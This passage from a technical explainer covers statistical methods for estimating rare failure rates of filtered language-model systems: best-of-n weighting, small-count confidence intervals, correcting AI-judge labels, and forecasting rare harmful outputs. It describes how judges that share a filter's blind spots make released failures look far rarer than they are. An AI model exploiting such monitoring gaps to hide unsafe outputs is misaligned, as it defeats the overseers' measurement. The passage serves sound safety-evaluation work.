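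The GPQA results also show why an evaluator should do these calculations for each prompt before averaging. With 64 candidate answers per question, nine checks raised the share of questions answered correctly by 4.8 percentage points. A forecast based on the judges' average error rates over all questions predicted a gain of 10.0 points, while one that used each calibration question's own candidates and verdicts, and averaged only at the end, predicted 4.6. The judges' error rates varied with question difficulty, which the overall averages did not reflect.

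### Best-of-n from one set of labels

Plain best-of-n has no approval rate, so an evaluator needs a different kind of weight. Suppose there are m labelled completions for a prompt, ranked from the safest risk score to the riskiest. The evaluator could draw n of them at random, note whether the safest-scoring one is unsafe, and repeat this for every possible choice of n. A formula gives the result directly:

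estimated failure rate = sum of C(m − j, n − 1) / C(m, n) over the unsafe completions,

where j is a completion's rank and C(m, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from m. The completion at rank j wins only if the other n − 1 in the batch all come from the m − j completions with riskier scores, and there are C(m − j, n − 1) ways for that to happen. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* derives the same estimator for the share of problems that a top-ranked answer solves.

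That 2021 paper builds on an earlier formula for the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds, and averages the results over all problems.

The estimate is unbiased because any n of the m independent completions are a fair sample of what the system would have generated in a batch of n. For illustration, take the six completions from the first section, and suppose people label those scoring 0.17, 0.81 and 0.93 unsafe. The weights for different batch sizes are:

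| Rank | Risk score | Label | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | safe | 1/6 | 5/15 | 10/20 | 10/15 |
| 2 | 0.17 | unsafe | 1/6 | 4/15 | 6/20 | 4/15 |
| 3 | 0.42 | safe | 1/6 | 3/15 | 3/20 | 1/15 |
| 4 | 0.66 | safe | 1/6 | 2/15 | 1/20 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.81 | unsafe | 1/6 | 1/15 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.93 | unsafe | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Estimated failure rate | | | 50% | 33% | 30% | 27% |

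An estimate from one prompt is very noisy, so the evaluator averages over many prompts. The n − 1 completions with the riskiest scores always have zero weight, so they need no labels. For best-of-four with six completions per prompt, the evaluator only needs to label the three with the safest scores.

Two simpler calculations give biased results. One draws the n completions with replacement, so the same completion can appear twice, making the batch effectively smaller than n. In the table's example, this gives 30% for best-of-four instead of 27%. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) compares such estimators for the best result of n trials and reports that, on average, drawing with replacement never overstates the expected maximum and can understate it. It also notes that statisticians have long accepted some bias in other problems, such as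 estimating a variance.

The other shortcut puts an estimated unsafe rate into a formula. With perfectly ranked scores, best-of-three fails with probability p³ on a prompt with an unsafe rate of p, or 12.5% if p is 50%. An evaluator who labels six completions and cubes the unsafe share will get 18.75% on average, because samples with too many unsafe completions raise the cube more than samples with too few lower it. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) proves that this shortcut is biased upwards and that counting subsets gives an unbiased estimate. With y unsafe completions out of m, the estimate for best-of-n is C(y, n) / C(m, n), the share of n-completion subsets that are entirely unsafe, which averages 12.5% here.

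Counting subsets works only if every prompt has at least n labelled completions. Estimating the rate for a larger n requires assumptions about the best scores, where data are scarcest. Iyengar's forecast of how often the top-scoring attempt would fix a software bug was 5 percentage points too high with score variation taken from the data, and 7 points too low with normally distributed variation.

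The method also works for a system that draws batches of n, stops at the first batch with an approved completion and releases the completion with the safest score. The evaluator adds up the weights of the unsafe completions that the filter approves, then divides by the estimated chance that a batch contains at least one approved completion. This chance is 1 − C(r, n) / C(m, n) if the filter rejects r of the m completions. With a threshold of 0.5 and batches of two, the six completions give 4/15 divided by 12/15, or 33%. The ratio has a small bias, and it is undefined for a prompt on which the filter rejects all m completions, so hard prompts need a larger m.

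### Labelling the released outputs instead

The alternative, labelling a random sample of released outputs, needs no approval rates or weights and works even if one attempt affects the next.

It is also more precise for the same number of labels when most failures come from hard prompts, because a reweighted estimate then depends on a few failures that each count several times. If failures are rare, the reweighted estimate needs about w times as many prompts for the same precision, where w is the average of 1/a among the unsafe released outputs. In the running example w is 5.1, but the evaluator needs only 4.2 times as many labels because they can skip the completions that the filter rejects.

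Reweighting makes up for this when the evaluator compares several systems, because they can share one labelled set. Ziegler told Filan that labelling released continuations would have taken four times as many labels, one set for each filter. With w at 5.1, a single reweighted set would have needed about as many labels as four direct sets to match their precision. For the story filters, the failures' weights suggest that w was below 2, in which case reweighting would have needed far fewer labels, but that estimate rests on the same handful of failures.

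The operator can reuse labels on unfiltered completions after changing the threshold. In the running example, the stricter filter, which misses 0.2% of unsafe completions, would approve about 4 of the unsafe completions on ordinary prompts and 16 on hard ones. With new weights of 1.70 and 8.22, the original labels give a released rate of 0.14%, matching the direct calculation. The operator could also use these labels to assess a more lenient filter, which is not possible with an audit of released outputs.

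For best-of-n, direct labelling takes one label per batch. Suppose an evaluator has 16 completions for a prompt and wants the failure rate of best-of-four. Splitting them into four batches and labelling the winners takes four labels. Counting subsets takes 13 labels and, if failures are rare and unrelated to rank, is about as precise as labelling 6.3 winners. Counting subsets therefore gives less information per label but more per completion, and the same labels can be reused for other batch sizes.

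An evaluator who knows the approval rates can also choose which released outputs to label. In the running example, the evaluator gets the most precise estimate by using about 60% of the labels on outputs for hard prompts, calculating the unsafe share separately for each kind of prompt, and combining the two shares in proportion to traffic. This method needs about a quarter as many labels as a random sample of released outputs to reach the same precision.

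## Few failures and imperfect labels

All of these estimates depend on counting unsafe outputs and labelling them correctly. A good filter may leave only two or three unsafe outputs, so a few labelling mistakes can outnumber the real failures.

### Zero to three failures

Suppose an evaluator labels 10,000 released outputs, one per prompt, and finds none unsafe. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000. That chance is about 5% when p is 3 in 10,000 and smaller when p is higher, so 3 in 10,000 is an upper 95% confidence limit. More generally, the limit after no failures in n independent labels is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. This is called the rule of three.

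If the evaluator does find failures, the exact interval gives a limit on each side. Its upper end is the rate at which a count this low or lower would occur only 2.5% of the time. Its lower end is the rate at which a count this high or higher would occur only 2.5% of the time. For 10,000 labels, the limits per 10,000 are:

| Failures found | Upper 95% limit | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0 to 3.7 |
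| 1 | 4.7 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 0.24 to 7.2 |
| 3 | 7.8 | 0.62 to 8.8 |

These limits assume that the evaluator fixed the number of labels in advance. A confidence sequence allows the evaluator to stop at any time, and its limit after 10,000 labels with no failures is about 12 in 10,000.

A good system can easily fail a test that allows no failures. Showing that a rate is below 1 in 100,000 this way takes 300,000 labels, and a system with half that rate would still produce at least one failure 78% of the time.

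### The interval for the story filter

Ziegler and colleagues' baseline filter approved about 72,700 of 100,033 story continuations, including two unsafe ones. The exact interval for the unsafe share of approved continuations is 0.3 to 9.9 per 100,000. They published a reweighted estimate of 3.0 per 100,000, with an interval of 0 to 7.0.

The published interval comes from a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new sample of prompts from the original sample, with replacement, and recalculates the estimate. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Here, a resample contains two failures on average, and about 98% of resamples contain five or fewer. Even without the weights, the bootstrap would therefore give 0 to 6.9 per 100,000, almost the same as the published interval.

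Both ends of that interval are too low. The lower end is zero because 14% of resamples contain neither failure, but a system that has failed twice can't have a failure rate of zero. The upper end is too low because resampling can repeat the two observed failures but can't add one that the original sample missed. If the true unsafe share were 7.0 per 100,000, a sample of this size would contain at most two failures 12% of the time, so that rate is consistent with the data. If the sample had contained no failures, the bootstrap interval would run from 0 to 0.

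The exact interval counts every failure equally, so it does not account for the high-weight failures that Ziegler and colleagues thought they had missed. A sample of 100,000 completions has about a 5% chance of missing a kind of failure that occurs 3 times in 100,000. If each of those failures had a weight of 100, the highest in their sample, they would add 0.3 percentage points to the released failure rate, a hundred times the reported figure.

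### Telling 2 from 3 per 100,000

Suppose two story filters have true rates of 2 and 3 per 100,000, and an evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. With a separate sample for each filter, the standard formula is

labels per filter = 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. This comes to 3.9 million labels per filter, or 78 times the size of the whole story test set for the pair.

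Testing both filters on the same labelled completions takes fewer labels because failures that both filters miss cancel out. The evaluator can replace p₁ + p₂ in the formula with the rate of failures that only one filter misses. If the filters share one failure per 100,000, that rate is 3 per 100,000, and one set of about 2.4 million labels is enough. In the story test, the baseline and the final filter missed the same continuation once, and each missed one that the other caught, so the counts give no evidence that either filter is better.

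### Many completions from one prompt

An evaluator who labels 100 completions for each of 100 prompts has 10,000 labels but only 100 prompts. If none of the completions are unsafe, the rule of three applies to the prompts. As many as 3% of all prompts could always produce unsafe text, and a sample of 100 would still miss them all 5% of the time. Without further assumptions, the upper limit on the failure rate is therefore 3%, not 0.03%.

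Even rewording a request can greatly change how often a model gives a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model under test. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording. With the worst of the 25 rewordings, it was 19%, a risk that 10,000 safe answers to the original request would not have revealed.

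If there are enough failures to measure how prompts vary, the evaluator can calculate the unsafe share for each prompt and treat those shares as the data:

standard error = standard deviation of the prompts' shares / √(number of prompts).

A bootstrap that resamples prompts with all their completions serves the same purpose. If several prompts are rewordings of one request, or come from one user, the evaluator should resample them as a group.

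Repeated completions increase the variance of the estimate by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of completions per prompt and ρ is the correlation between two completions for the same prompt. In the running example, ρ is 0.62 for unfiltered completions, so 100 completions for each of 100 prompts are worth about 160 independent ones. For released outputs ρ is only 0.036, because even hard prompts seldom lead to an unsafe release, and the same number of labels is worth about 2,200. For a fixed number of labels, one output from each of many prompts gives the most precise estimate.

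### Correcting a judge's labels

Human labels are expensive, so evaluators often use a language model as a judge. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.05%, and the judge flags 90% of unsafe outputs and 0.5% of safe ones. In 100,000 outputs, it flags 45 of the 50 unsafe ones and about 500 safe ones. The reported failure rate is then 0.54%, nearly eleven times the true rate, and about 92% of the flagged outputs are safe.

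In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for diagnostic tests that works equally well for a judge:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate).

In the example this is (0.545% − 0.5%) / (90% − 0.5%), which gives the correct 0.05%. But at such a low failure rate, the estimate is extremely sensitive to the assumed false-alarm rate. If the evaluator assumed 0.4%, the corrected estimate would be 0.16%, and if they assumed 0.6%, it would be −0.06%, which is impossible. If the evaluator estimates the false-alarm rate from 2,000 safe outputs labelled by people, that rate has a standard error of 0.16 percentage points, about three times the failure rate.

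In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give a confidence interval for this correction that includes the uncertainty about the judge's accuracy. They tested it on win rates for six models on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two chatbots' answers. They used 10% of the votes to measure the judge's accuracy, and their 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time. The method assumes that the judge has the same error rates on the new outputs as on the human-labelled ones, but it allows the share of failures to differ.

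They also worked out when this correction beats using the same number of human labels to estimate the rate directly. Their condition implies that a judge equally accurate on safe and unsafe outputs must be at least 85% accurate when half the outputs are failures, which is the easiest case, and 99.95% accurate when 0.05% are. None of the seven judges they measured on Chatbot Arena met the condition, even for win rates. With the judge in the example, reducing the standard error to 0.01 percentage points would take about 620,000 human labels to measure the false-alarm rate, compared with 50,000 to estimate the failure rate directly.

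Prediction-powered inference is an alternative that corrects the measured failure rate without estimating the judge's error rates. It calculates the failure rate from the judge's labels on all outputs, then adds the average difference between the human and judge labels on a small sample. The estimate is unbiased if people label a random sample of the same outputs. A tuned version gives the judge's labels less weight when they are less informative.

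*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes, using 40 to 50 human votes for each pair of models. The tuned version gave 90% intervals that were 27 to 30 percentage points wide and had close to the intended coverage, while the Rogan–Gladen correction gave intervals 76 to 96 points wide. However, the simulations covered only true rates between 10% and 90%. For the example's judge and a failure rate of 0.05%, the paper's variance formulas imply that the plain version needs about ten times as many human labels as direct labelling, and that the tuned version needs only 7% fewer than direct labelling.

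An operator may only need to show that the failure rate is below some limit. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) calculate the share of outputs the judge would flag if the failure rate were exactly at the limit, then subtract a margin for uncertainty about the judge. This controls the risk of certifying an unsafe system. Their main illustration uses a limit of 25%. With a limit of 0.1% and 2,000 human-labelled safe outputs, the example's judge would have to flag less than 0.33% of a system's outputs for the system to pass. The judge flags 0.5% of safe outputs, so even a system that never failed would not pass.

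An interval calculation can account for both judge errors and dependence between outputs. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses an automatic judge to estimate how often different reviewers of a scientific paper make similar points. Each round of its bootstrap resamples whole papers and draws new values for the judge's error rates. The calculation assumes that error rates measured on pairs involving AI reviews also apply to pairs of human reviews, which nobody had tested.

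When failures are very rare, it's probably better to have people check every output the judge flags. In the example, that takes about 545 labels per 100,000 outputs. The checkers confirm 45 failures and discard the false alarms, and dividing 45 by the judge's 90% catch rate gives the correct total of 50. The false-alarm rate no longer matters, but the correction now depends entirely on the catch rate.

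### A judge with the filter's blind spots

An evaluator can badly overestimate the filter's catch rate if the judge makes the same mistakes as the filter. In the extreme case, the evaluator uses the filter itself as the judge, with the same threshold. Every released output has already passed it, so the measured failure rate is zero, whatever the true rate. A different model trained on similar data could also miss many of the failures that the filter missed.

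In the running example, the system with no retry cap gives 446 unsafe answers per 100,000 prompts. Suppose a judge catches 90% of all unsafe completions the generator writes, but only 20% of those the filter approves. The filter approves 1% of unsafe completions, so these have almost no effect on the judge's measured accuracy, and an evaluator who tests the judge on unfiltered completions will conclude that it catches 90%. On the released outputs, it catches only 89 of the 446. Dividing 89 by 0.9 to correct for missed failures gives a failure rate of 0.10%, less than a quarter of the true 0.45%.

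Judges share blind spots, as Iyengar's eight judges did on mathematics problems. A judge's accuracy can also vary greatly with the source of the text. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) used judges to compare Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on biology exam questions. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but one judge's uncorrected labels put it 12.7 points behind. A Rogan–Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models put Gemma even further behind, by 33 points (95% interval 19 to 49). The judge could barely distinguish Gemma's correct answers from its incorrect ones, though it did better on Qwen's. Prediction-powered inference with separate human labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated the gap at about 15 points.

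The evaluator therefore has to measure the catch rate on completions that the filter approved, few of which are unsafe. In the running example, finding 100 unsafe ones would take about 83,000 human labels on randomly chosen approved completions, but only about 2,350 on approved completions for hard prompts. Hard prompts account for 95% of the unsafe completions, so the catch rate on them would be a good guide to the overall rate, although the judge might do worse on the other 5%. Texts that people write to fool the filter are easier to collect, but they may not resemble the mistakes the generator makes on its own.

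People must also label some of the approved completions that the judge considers safe. Hajihashemi and Shen (2026), in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, build this into a system where a cheap verifier accepts each answer, rejects it, or, if uncertain, refers it to an expensive, reliable check. The system also sends a small random share of the accepted answers to that check, because a verifier that was too lenient could otherwise go on accepting wrong answers undetected. It weights each of these results by 1 divided by the probability that the answer would be checked.

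Human labels are imperfect. Two people labelled each story continuation for Ziegler and colleagues, and a third settled disagreements. The filters missed four continuations labelled unsafe in total, and the researchers considered only one of them clearly injurious. In another, somebody tells a character that he didn't look good last time, which could mean he was hurt or drunk. If 1 in 10,000 safe continuations were wrongly labelled unsafe, there would be about seven false failures among the 72,700 continuations that the baseline filter approved. The researchers found only two labelled unsafe in that set.

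### Estimating failures before they happen

When a test finds no failures, the evaluator may still be able to estimate how likely they are. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) do this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* by measuring the probability that each test prompt produces a bad output, even when that probability is far too small for one to appear in the test. They then use the ten highest probabilities to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of prompts.

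In their model, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by a constant factor. Suppose the highest probability is typically one in a million among 100 prompts and one in 10,000 among 1,000. The base-10 logarithm has gone from −6 to −4, so the factor is 2/3. The forecast is then 10^−2.67, or 0.2%, for 10,000 prompts and 1.7% for 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk across 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Across a wider range of test sizes, forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and 34% were too low. Most of these tests used the probability of a particular sentence or keyword as a stand-in for harmful instructions.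 The method also assumes that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. For a filtered system, the evaluator would need each prompt's released failure rate instead of its raw unsafe rate.

Measuring such small probabilities is itself difficult. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, generate many completions in parallel and pause at intervals to sort the partial texts into groups. They make extra copies in groups that seem more likely to end in the rare behaviour and drop some texts from the others. They then reweight the texts so that each group's total probability stays the same, which makes the estimate unbiased even if the grouping is poor.

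For harmful requests in three categories, estimates from 1,024 samples of a Llama model differed from the reference rates by 14%, 16% and 26% on average over five runs. The reference rates were between 0.25% and 3.8%. A harder test estimated the rate of toxic continuations of a story, for which the reference rate was 1.24 per 100,000. Three versions of the method averaged 1.19 to 1.29 per 100,000 over 40 runs, but single runs had standard deviations of 2.0 to 2.9 per 100,000, so one run could easily be wrong by more than the rate itself. The reference rate is also uncertain because it comes from 13 toxic continuations in about a million ordinary samples, which gives an exact interval of 0.7 to 2.1 per 100,000.
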